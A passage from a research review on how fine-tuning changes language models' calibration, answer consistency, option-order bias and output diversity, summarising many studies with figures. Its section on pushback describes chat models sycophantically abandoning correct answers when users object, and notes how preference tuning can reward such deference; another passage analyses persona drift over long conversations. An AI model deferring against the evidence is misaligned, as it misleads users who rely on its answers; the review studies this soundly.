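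However, some of the effect may come from differences between the two prompts other than the supposed author. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and one had an extra turn of conversation. The comparison also covered only fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning created the bias.

### When confidence should match accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of when a model should be calibrated over meanings rather than exact wordings. Pretraining trains a model only to predict tokens, so it is not obvious why the model should become calibrated over meanings.

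Suppose a base model answers "Paris" 90% of the time on a type of question where "Paris" is right only 70% of the time. If the model can work out from the question alone that it will probably say "Paris", simply lowering the probability of that answer would improve its predictions, and it should already have learned to do this during pretraining. On this account, calibration depends on whether the model can in effect predict the distribution of its answers before it starts to write.

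The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated on short factual answers regardless of phrasing, and Nakkiran and colleagues found this even in models with under a billion parameters. It also explains why DPO harmed calibration more than SFT in the Mistral models they compared, since SFT uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, should break calibration too, because the model can't predict its final answer at the start. Nakkiran and colleagues propose testing this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where this distribution is easy for the add-on to learn, repeated samples should be well calibrated.

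The theory is about how often a model gives each answer. It does not predict whether a percentage the model states after reasoning will be accurate.

### Possible causes of overconfidence

The form of the SFT examples may be one cause of overconfidence. At each step, training treats the example's next token as entirely right and every other token as wrong, which pushes probabilities towards 100%. But pretraining also uses single next tokens as targets and produces well-calibrated models, so these targets cannot be the whole cause. The difference may be that pretraining covers so much text that similar openings continue in many different ways, while an SFT dataset is small and narrow.

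The choice of fine-tuning examples affects calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on three datasets. Its calibration error on MMLU was 0.113 after training on Alpaca, 0.050 after Tulu3Mixture and 0.038 after OpenHermes. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features more alike, which raises the mathematical upper limit on its calibration error outside the training data. Their evidence for the change in features comes from earlier studies, and a higher limit makes a larger error possible but doesn't prove that one will occur.

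Reward models may also contribute to overconfidence. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used with PPO often favor confident answers whether or not they are right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, gave an average score of 4.0 to plain statements, 0.8 to statements with a strengthening phrase and −1.9 to statements with a hedge.

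That reward model scored plain statements highest, above more emphatic ones, and penalised hedging heavily. In the formula for the optimum, a reward gap of 5.9 between a plain answer and a hedged one multiplies the odds of the plain answer by about 360 when β is 1, and by far more at the smaller values developers use. A reward like this would remove justified expressions of doubt as well as unnecessary hedging. It can't explain the overconfidence in Huang and colleagues' models, whose only fine-tuning was SFT.

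Benchmark scoring may also encourage guessing. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai and colleagues argues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who choose training methods by benchmark score will tend to choose the ones that produce guesses.

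Kalai and colleagues propose that a confident error should cost more than an admission of ignorance. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, answering pays off only when the chance of being right, $p$, satisfies:

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, the threshold is zero. With a penalty of one point it is 50%, and with three points it is 75%.

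This argument is a better explanation of why models rarely abstain than of why their probabilities are inflated. On a multiple-choice test, a model gets the same score for choosing the right letter at 40% confidence as at 99%, so the scoring neither discourages nor rewards overconfidence. The penalty works only if the model has a reasonable estimate of $p$.

The blogger nostalgebraist's *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* proposes a cause in the way models generate text. During pretraining, the text always comes from somebody else, so anything unfamiliar is new information. If a physics professor writes that a certain method is the state of the art in an obscure field, the claim is probably true and the rest of the document will probably agree with it. A model that learns to trust such claims makes better predictions.

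The same habit is harmful when the model writes the text itself. An unfamiliar claim is then one the model made up, so the model learns nothing about the world by reading it back. nostalgebraist argues that fine-tuning makes this worse, because it trains the model to write as an ideal expert on whatever task it receives. Experts' statements are reliable, and experts seldom correct what they wrote a paragraph earlier.

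Suppose a model is 30% sure of a date and writes it in an expert's voice. If dates in expert writing are right 95% of the time, the model will continue as though the date were 95% certain. This would explain both why fine-tuned models are confident and why they fail to correct themselves.

nostalgebraist ran no experiment. The own-answer effect fits the argument fairly well, since the assistant is supposed to be the expert and the user is not. But the argument can't explain the main MMLU results, in which researchers read the model's confidence from the first letter of its answer, before it had written anything it could mistake for evidence. It applies better to long answers. One commenter pointed out that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, sometimes stopped before stating a fact it hadn't yet worked out and went back to derive it, so reasoning training may weaken the habit.

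The same post gives a more practical reason for overconfidence. An annotator who knows the truth can write a good example answer, but writing a good "I don't know" also requires knowing what the model doesn't know. Examples written without this knowledge teach a model to sound informed on every subject.

The evidence suggests that more than one of these causes contributes to poor calibration. SFT alone can raise confidence without improving accuracy, as Huang and colleagues' multilingual tests show. Preference tuning can then make calibration worse, as it did in the Mistral models.

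### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to rescale the probabilities after training, using the same temperature formula as in sampling. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models on three tests. With four options, this lowers a confidence of 95% to about 63% if the other three are equally likely.

Finding the right temperature requires questions with known answers, and the best value may differ between subjects. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no single temperature can fix.

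In Tian and colleagues' tests, rescaling worked better on stated confidence than on the frequency of an answer among samples. For GPT-4 on SciQ, it lowered the error of a single stated percentage from 0.201 to 0.084, but the error of the sampled frequencies only from 0.219 to 0.165. This may be because rescaling can't reduce the 100% frequency of an answer that appears in all ten samples.

*Relying on the Unreliable* reports that models preferred emphatic phrases to hedges even at the highest temperature setting. Adjusting the temperature can therefore correct a model's probabilities but leave its wording just as misleading.

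Label smoothing changes the SFT targets instead. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the training target gives the example's token 90% of the probability, plus a tiny share of the remaining 10%, which it spreads evenly over the whole vocabulary. Near-certainty now raises the loss. These are Huang and colleagues' MMLU results for models they trained on Tulu3Mixture:

| Model | Error without smoothing | Error with smoothing | Change in accuracy |
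|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | −0.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | +0.3 points |
| Llama3-8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | −0.5 points |

The method also worked across languages. In the later study, it lowered Gemma2-2B's error on GlobalMMLU after OpenHermes training from 0.317 to 0.044. The reduction was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-ProX, where the error fell from 0.159 to 0.153.

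Huang and colleagues found that smoothing helped little in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They show mathematically that a large vocabulary and a small internal representation limit how far a model can concentrate its probability. Smoothing only corrects overconfidence, so it has less to correct in such models. Gemma2-2B is also small, but they say the way it limits its scores makes overconfidence possible.

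Label smoothing is crude because it lowers the target probability for the correct answer by the same amount whether or not the model knows that answer. These tests were all multiple choice, so they provide little evidence about its effect on longer writing, where it gives a little probability to every wrong word.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) adjusts a fine-tuned model's confidence by comparing it with the base model's, without changing either model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) instead adds another round of fine-tuning aimed at calibration. In its tests on models based on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, the original DPO versions were the worst calibrated, temperature rescaling improved them, and the extra training gave the lowest calibration error.

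Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest improving calibration without training by copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident it is. This lowered the average error from 0.29 to 0.19 when they measured confidence by the probability of "true", from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for verbal ratings. The error for verbal ratings was then lower than the base models' 0.34, but the error for "true" was still about twice the base models'.

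Much of this gain probably comes from lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Three of the four options were wrong, so almost any reduction would have helped. Confidence did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones wherever the answer appeared.

Training a model on its own successes and failures is a more promising way to teach it how likely it is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a 52-billion-parameter model, then trained the model to predict the share it would get right. The samples show what the model knows, which a human annotator can't see. On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On school mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.62, but it rose to 0.75 when the researchers added three other kinds of task to the training.

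Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method of *Beyond Binary Rewards*, makes the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer and scores both:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second term is the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. At $p = 0.7$, the average reward is 0.49 if the model gives its confidence as 70% and 0.40 if it gives 100%. Under ordinary RLVR, the average reward would be 0.70 in both cases, so training would not reward accurate confidence.

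Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best policy is still to give the most likely answer every time. RLCR can therefore make a model's stated confidence calibrated without making its answers more varied.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* warns that users may trust a well-calibrated model too much, even though one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is wrong.

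### Models tested in 2026

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. Several others were reasonably accurate but scored worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence. Larger models and more reasoning generally gave better results, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always beat older ones.

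Reasoning does not help every model. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asked models questions about videos that did not contain the answer. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 4 to 13 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions. Reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning barely changed its calibration score. In all the models, most failures involved an invented detail of the video, so the problem was not only that models misstated their confidence.

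Models have some information about their own errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking, a chance to withdraw their answers on four datasets. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, they withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. But the paper concludes that reported confidence depends more on how committed a model is to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

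*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists four training methods that give models a separate reward for declining to answer, but finds that the benchmarks used to rank models still don't score abstention separately. A model that is 85% accurate and abstains on 5% of questions can look the same on a leaderboard as one that is 85% accurate and abstains on 40%.

Overconfidence persists in some of the newest models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) used two GPT-6 models and several specialised models to detect false statements in text. The GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the specialised ones. Among the specialised models, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the model only 15%. A model's calibration on one test may therefore be a poor guide to how much to trust it on another task.

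## Whether fine-tuned models answer more consistently

When asked the same question repeatedly, a fine-tuned model usually gives the same answer more often than its base model does. It is much less clear that fine-tuning keeps the answer the same when someone rewords the question, reorders the options or objects to the reply.

### Repeated samples

Yang and colleagues attribute the stability of fine-tuned models to their low branching factor, which means that there are few plausible next words to choose from, even with looser sampling. In their tests on science questions, looser sampling reduced the accuracy of base models more than that of fine-tuned ones. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which therefore reasons at length before answering, lost 10% of its accuracy, half as much as the ordinary fine-tuned model of that size.

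They also measured how much scores on the same science questions varied when they resampled the answers. The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points, for one answer per question and for a majority vote over 16 answers.

| Llama model | 70B, one answer | 70B, vote of 16 | 8B, one answer | 8B, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.8 | 9.2 | 36.4 | 14.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 16.4 | 5.1 | 31.5 | 12.9 |
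| Distilled, long reasoning | 14.3 | 3.2 | 27.1 | 9.1 |

Higher accuracy limits how much a model's answers can vary, but it can't explain the gap between the first two 70-billion-parameter models, which were about equally accurate at these settings.

Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of this stability. It correctly ranks the three models at each size, but it does not predict differences in stability between sizes. Both long-reasoning models had a branching factor of 1.23, yet the smaller one's scores varied almost twice as much.

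Long reasoning may stabilise answers because a model's choices narrow as it writes, so few options remain by the time it gives its final answer. The training must also have contributed, because the long-reasoning models still had the lower branching factor, even in the first few words, when all the answers were cut to the same length.

In another test, they kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of the distilled 8-billion-parameter model's answers and used the same model to generate new endings. Accuracy dropped substantially in both cases. They conclude that the answer is largely determined early, and advise anyone who wants varied attempts to sample new continuations from near the start. The advice is sensible, but the drop is puzzling, because if the openings are ordinary samples and the endings are generated at the same settings, the finished answers have the same distribution as the originals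 and their average accuracy should not change. Something else in the set-up, such as how the openings were chosen, probably contributed to the drop.

### How a narrow answer can depend on the wording

Entropy over wordings has two parts, as it did over contexts. One part comes from chance within a single wording and the other from the choice of wording. Fine-tuning usually lowers the first part, but not necessarily the second.

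Suppose a base model answers "yes" 60% of the time to one wording of a question and 40% of the time to another, and that after fine-tuning the figures are 95% and 5%. If users choose the two wordings equally often, the total entropy of the answers is 1 bit both before and after. Fine-tuning reduces the part due to chance from 0.97 bits to 0.29 and raises the part due to wording from 0.03 to 0.71.

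Uniform sharpening would be enough to make a model's answers depend more on wording. If a model splits 60-40 between two answers under one wording and 40-60 under another, raising the odds to a power of about 7 turns those splits into 95-5 and 5-95, so the two wordings usually get different answers.

### Rewordings and formats

The broadest comparison suggests that fine-tuned models usually answer more consistently than their base models when a prompt's format or wording changes. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Almost all the fine-tuned models were less sensitive to the template than their base models. The result also held for open-ended requests when the wording itself was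 changed.

Their measure is unusual because it covers more than the model's answer. They hide different combinations of words in a question, calculate how much each combination contributes to the model's score for the correct answer, and compare these contributions under two templates. In one example, the model had to choose which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed its choice from dogs to chickens. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" together hardly changed, but the contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

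The score is an average percentage difference and can't exceed 2. It ranged from 1.27 for a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 1.75 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, so even the best model was unstable by this measure. Most of the important contributions changed a good deal even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues found that models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers, but their measure also counts a lot of change that no user would notice.

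They credit supervised fine-tuning for the improvement. But developers' released chat models have often been through preference tuning as well, so the comparison can't show which stage was responsible. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it was supervised fine-tuning. Its conventionally fine-tuned models were often more sensitive to misspellings, rewordings and changes of format than their base models. For Llama-3-8B, this was true with every training dataset. Conventional supervised fine-tuning computes its loss only on the example answer. The models were consistently less sensitive when the answer's tokens were given less weight.

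The two studies used different measures and different fine-tuned models, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. At the least, SFT doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore irrelevant details of a prompt.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, followed the same models through further training, which is a better test of causation. The models judged whether a passage answers a search query. Choi wrote the instruction in ten ways and took the standard deviation of the ten ranking scores, which run from 0 to 1. Choi started with instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and, for each size, fine-tuned one version on a short instruction and another on a detailed one. None of the ten test instructions appeared in training.

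| Model | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

The smallest model's scores had ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the instruction, and training brought them all to between 0.45 and 0.55. The 8-billion-parameter model was already stable before training. Neither of its two trained versions differed from the original by a statistically reliable amount, but they did differ reliably from each other. A large model trained on one fixed instruction may therefore become either more or less sensitive to changes in the instruction, depending on how the training instruction was phrased. The same comparison on Gemma-2-9B found a difference in the same direction but was inconclusive, and Mistral-7B did not show the effect.

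The result also depended on the scoring method. On a second task, which matched products to searches, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed to become more sensitive after training when Choi let it write its answer. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, sensitivity did not consistently increase. The model almost always wrote a valid label, so badly formatted answers can't explain the difference. On both tasks, Choi compared overall scores, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

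In a strict test of format, fine-tuning improved accuracy more reliably than consistency. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, labelled the same options with letters, numerals or Roman numerals and told models to reply with the label alone. One fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 81% with numerals, 47% with letters and 8% with Roman numerals. They also compared five fine-tuned models with their base versions, with and without examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy in nine of these ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between formats in only five.

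Much of this gap comes from models using the wrong answer format rather than choosing a different option. Many answered with a numeral when the instruction called for a letter, and the scoring counted "2" as wrong even if the second option was correct. The comparison can also make a poor base model look consistent. If it fails with every kind of label, it has no gap, and a fine-tuned version that learns to handle numerals will look less consistent. The models also ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have made some of them worse at following the instruction.

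### The order of options

Option order still affects some current models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a set of four-option questions with the correct answer placed first in every question, then second, third and fourth. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
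|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less affected by position bias. This is only roughly true when models answer directly, since the largest Qwen3 model did worse than one with 8 billion parameters. Reasoning reduced the bias more reliably than size did, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had even less position bias in its "thinking" mode, which reasons at greater length. A model that works out an answer before looking for its label is less likely to default to a particular position.

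The improvement did not carry over fully to other languages. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning. Including examples in the prompt could also widen the gap. Five solved questions raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points, possibly because the correct labels in such examples are unevenly distributed.

These results show that fine-tuned models can have this bias and that changing how they answer can remove much of it. Because all of the models were fine-tuned, the results don't show whether fine-tuning created the bias or reduced an existing one.

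### Values and opinions

Base models seem to be more consistent than fine-tuned ones on questions of value. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in four languages. They compared a model's answers across rewordings, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question, and across related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal.

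The researchers recorded the probability a model gave each answer option and measured how much these probabilities changed across related questions. A model that switches from certain support to certain opposition scores 0.46, and lower scores mean more consistent answers. The average was 0.12 for the Llama 3 base model with 70 billion parameters and 0.19 for its fine-tuned version. The other base models were also more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. On rewordings alone, the fine-tuned Llama 3 model appears to be the only exception, based on the paper's chart, but a sentence in the paper contradicts the chart.

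The fine-tuned model's consistency also varied more between topics. It scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while the base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1. The human participants were also consistent on some topics and not on others.

These models are now old, and the measure gives better scores to models that spread their probability across answers. In the earlier example, two wordings move a base model from 60-40 to 40-60 and a fine-tuned model from 95-5 to 5-95. Both models change their preferred answer, but the base model scores about 0.07 and the fine-tuned one about 0.38. A model that always split its probability evenly would score zero, the best possible score, despite having no preference. The base model's low and even scores could therefore reflect weak preferences as much as stable ones.

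The comparison with people has the same problem. Moore and colleagues found that large models were at least as consistent as their human participants. But participants could only pick an option, which was scored as complete certainty, so any change of mind counted as a full reversal.

A fairer test would measure both how often the model's most likely answer changes and how strongly the model prefers it. Either way, the fine-tuned model's inconsistency affects users, because someone who asks once about euthanasia may get a firm answer that the model would have reversed if asked a related question.

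Opinions may also reasonably differ across related questions. For example, a person may think euthanasia is immoral and still want it to be legal. Rewording the same question is a better test of consistency because only the phrasing changes.

### Pushback and long conversations

Chat models often abandon a correct answer when the user expresses doubt. This is a form of sycophancy, and it can occur even in a model that always gives the same first answer. For example, a model might say "Canberra" whenever users ask for the capital of Australia, but withdraw that answer if they reply "Are you sure?"

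Preference tuning can make a model give in to unfounded objections if raters like being agreed with. Suppose a model gives in 10% of the time before tuning, and the reward for giving in is 0.1 higher than for keeping its answer. By the formula for the optimum, the tuned model will give in 23% of the time at β = 0.1 and 45% at β = 0.05. At β = 0.01 it will give in almost always, so it will respond to objections very consistently but contradict the answers it gave just before them.

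A model that defers to the user does not necessarily lack confidence in its answer. If training rewarded deference, the model can defer despite having the bias towards its own answers that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

Consistency training tries to remove such effects directly. A developer pairs prompts that should get the same answer, one with an added cue such as the user's opinion, and trains the model to respond alike to both. Moore and colleagues cite *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua and colleagues, 2024) as an example. Choi describes a related method, contrastive instruction tuning, which uses rewordings of the same instruction and helps models handle phrasings they have not seen.

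A model can be trained to give the same answer with and without a cue, such as a user's displeasure. If the target is whatever the model says without the cue, training preserves its mistakes along with its correct answers. The model could also learn to keep its answer even when a user points out a real error. The training pairs therefore need to distinguish objections that give an argument from those that only express displeasure.

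Moore and colleagues warn that longer conversations may shift a model's behavior dramatically, so a model may not keep the same character throughout. If fine-tuning mainly makes one character, the Assistant, much more likely than the others, then evidence from the conversation can gradually undo this. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the Assistant, and each turn is 1.5 times as likely to appear in a conversation with some other character as in one with the Assistant. After 17 turns the odds would be about even, even though no single turn would look like an attempt to change the model's behavior.

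Turns in a real conversation are not independent evidence of which character the model is playing, and many of them will favour the Assistant. A long debugging session contains little that suggests another character, while a long role-play contains a lot. The model's own replies also become part of the text it continues. Yang and colleagues found that models grow more predictable as their own output accumulates, which could stabilise the Assistant or equally entrench a different character once one has appeared. A test that uses single-turn questions would miss both effects.

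### Agreement and correctness

Majority voting shows why consistency and accuracy need separate measures. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of samples, and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve different wrong answers. The right answer is eight times as common as any wrong one, so a majority vote over 15 samples selects it more than 90% of the time.

A second model is also right in 40% of samples, but the other 60% all give the same wrong answer. A vote over 15 samples is right only 21% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 2% of the time. Adding samples makes the result worse because the vote becomes more likely to select the model's most common answer, which is wrong.

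Both models score 40% when tested with one sample per question. The second scores higher on consistency, since two of its samples agree 52% of the time, compared with 19% for the first. Fine-tuning that replaces a model's varied wrong answers with a single repeated one would therefore raise consistency and leave single-sample accuracy unchanged, but make majority voting fail. Karouzos and colleagues found a milder case of this on TruthfulQA, where voting did worse than a single answer.

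Voting across different wordings of a question can help when a model keeps giving the same answer to each wording but its answers differ between wordings. If four wordings in ten lead to the right answer and the other six lead to six different wrong ones, repeating any one wording will only produce the same answer again. Asking once with each wording reveals the disagreement and makes the right answer the most common. Voting still fails if most of the wordings lead to the same mistake.

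## Attempts to bring back the lost range

To get a different answer from a fine-tuned model, a user can change the sampling settings, rewrite the prompt or train the model again. These attempts are the most direct test of whether fine-tuning erases the other contexts a base model could write from or only makes them unlikely. New settings and prompts don't change the model's weights, so any answer they bring back is one the model could still produce. Further training is weaker evidence because it may teach the model a lost answer again.

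### Temperature and extra samples

Raising the temperature leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, and it does the most harm where only one word fits. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, each word of a 100-word story has a 0.1% chance of being a particular blunder. About one story in ten then contains a blunder. At a temperature of 2, the chance rises to about 3% per word, and 96% of stories contain at least one.

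Wu and Farnia found a similar trade-off in OLMo. Raising the temperature to about 1.9 made the model's continuations as varied as its training text, but more of them were unlike any real continuation, and they scored as less plausible under a separate language model. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* reports that Peeperkorn and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between temperature and creativity.

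Part of the problem is that temperature works on one token at a time. Suppose a model sets 60% of its stories in a lighthouse and always continues them the same way. The other 40% open in a market and continue in ten equally likely ways. Doubling the temperature at each token lowers the lighthouse story's share to 55%. Applying the same temperature to the probabilities of whole stories lowers it to 28%, because each of the ten market stories gains probability separately.

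Applying a temperature to whole answers could in principle undo uniform sharpening, such as the kind typicality bias would cause. But this is hard to do during ordinary sampling, because choosing the first word would require the probabilities of complete answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gets a similar effect by changing the training.

Drawing more samples has limits too. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) tested models that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The models solved no additional theorems when given 64 attempts instead of 32, but they kept solving new ones when the prompts included a skeleton of the proof. Adding irrelevant comments to the prompt made the results worse, so changing the prompt at random did not help.

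Repeated sampling therefore missed some proofs that could still be generated, though a skeleton also provides help that the plain prompt does not. Yang's test of ProRL was less encouraging, since that model seldom reached the right answer even when given a nearly complete solution.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompting method that leaves the model's settings unchanged. For example, the user asks the model for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each. A variant asks only for answers with a probability below some limit, such as 10%. Lowering the limit makes the answers more varied.

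The theory behind this method is that a narrowed model's most typical response depends on what the prompt asks for. The model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, and a typical list of jokes when asked for five. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the most typical response is a distribution of jokes, which Zhang and colleagues argue can approximate the one the model learned in pretraining.

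Tests of the method covered poems, stories and jokes, using models from 2025 such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Measured by embeddings, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as answers requested one at a time. The larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller models from the same developers. Asking for several answers lowered the quality somewhat, but less in the larger models.

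The comparison with a base model used Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with published versions from each stage of fine-tuning. The base model's diversity score for poems was 45.4%. When asked for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it scored about 30% at both stages.

Zhang and colleagues describe the new prompt as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity. That figure is the total after DPO with the new prompt, and it includes the 23.8% that remained with ordinary prompting. The new prompt therefore reversed about 56% of the loss. This result comes from one model and one kind of writing.

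People noticed the difference as well. Annotators compared pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, where a plain list helped little.

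The variety can be useful outside creative writing. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each prompting method, then trained three small models on the problems, with solutions from another model. The small models averaged 32.8% on mathematics tests before this training. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, which were the least varied. It rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 37.5% with the best version of verbalized sampling.

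### Whether a list is a sample

When a user asks for five jokes in one reply, the model writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. The jokes are therefore not independent samples, and the model might still give every user the same list.

The main diversity score could be high despite such repetition. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers to each prompt, five per reply. If a model gave the same five poems in all six replies, 360 of the 435 possible pairs of answers would still consist of two different poems, so the average distance would be 83% of its value for 30 different poems. A model that wrote one poem 30 times would score zero. The list would therefore score much better than the single repeated poem. It would help a user who wants five ideas, but two users would get the same five.

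Models repeat words across lists. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) used a test that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of all the words it gave. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. Changing the models' weights to favor more creative answers lowered the top ten words' share by 10.2 percentage points.

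A better test would take one answer at random from each reply. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by simulating conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. At each turn the model wrote several possible replies and the software picked one at random, in some runs weighting the choice by the probabilities the model had stated. The simulated donations were closer to those of real participants than with ordinary prompting, although the replies were still harder to read than people's. The closer match suggests that the gain isn't confined to differences within a list.

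The result for US states also needs caution. When asked directly for a state, models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead listed states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12, where zero is a perfect match).

These were probabilities the model stated, not the frequencies of its answers. A well-informed person could also guess that writers mention California more often than Delaware. RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's training data. In a broader test, Zhang and colleagues counted actual answers to 40 questions that each had at least 20 correct answers. Verbalized sampling covered more of the correct answers than plain lists did and came closer to the corpus frequencies, and almost all its answers were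 still correct.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) cites several papers, including one from a different team, that found less mode collapse when a prompt asked for multiple answers. The general effect therefore has wider support than the 66.8% figure.

These results are good evidence against the strongest form of the narrowed-worlds claim. A model that had lost every other story could not write different ones just because the prompt asked for five. The results fit the weaker form, in which fine-tuning makes other contexts less likely and a different request makes them more likely again. They don't establish that contexts explain the added variety, since the model may be avoiding what it has already written.

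### What base models can imitate

Conversely, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether base models can produce what fine-tuned models do. They gave base models example answers and rough hints about the desired content. The base models then wrote answers as similar to those of fine-tuned models as the fine-tuned models' answers were to each other.

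Lake and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures useful behavior the base model already had without extending it. The hints contained part of the answer, so they may have caused some of the similarity. But the conclusion agrees with the experiment in which a few words from a fine-tuned model were enough to narrow a base model's output.

They attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful text and to the longer, combined answers mentioned earlier. If so, the contexts are still present but now appear together in one reply. However, Karouzos and colleagues' results on correct answers show that removing errors explains only part of the loss.

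Their recovery experiment leaves open whether the fine-tuned model has lost anything. A base model that can imitate an assistant can write in that context as well as others, but the fine-tuned model might still have lost the others.

### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues tested this more directly by training models towards one side of a disagreement and then telling them to take the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. For example, a question about whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible tests how comfortable the respondent is with uncertainty.

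For each value, they trained one copy of each model towards each side, for a total of 12 training runs per model. They kept all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, out of training. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

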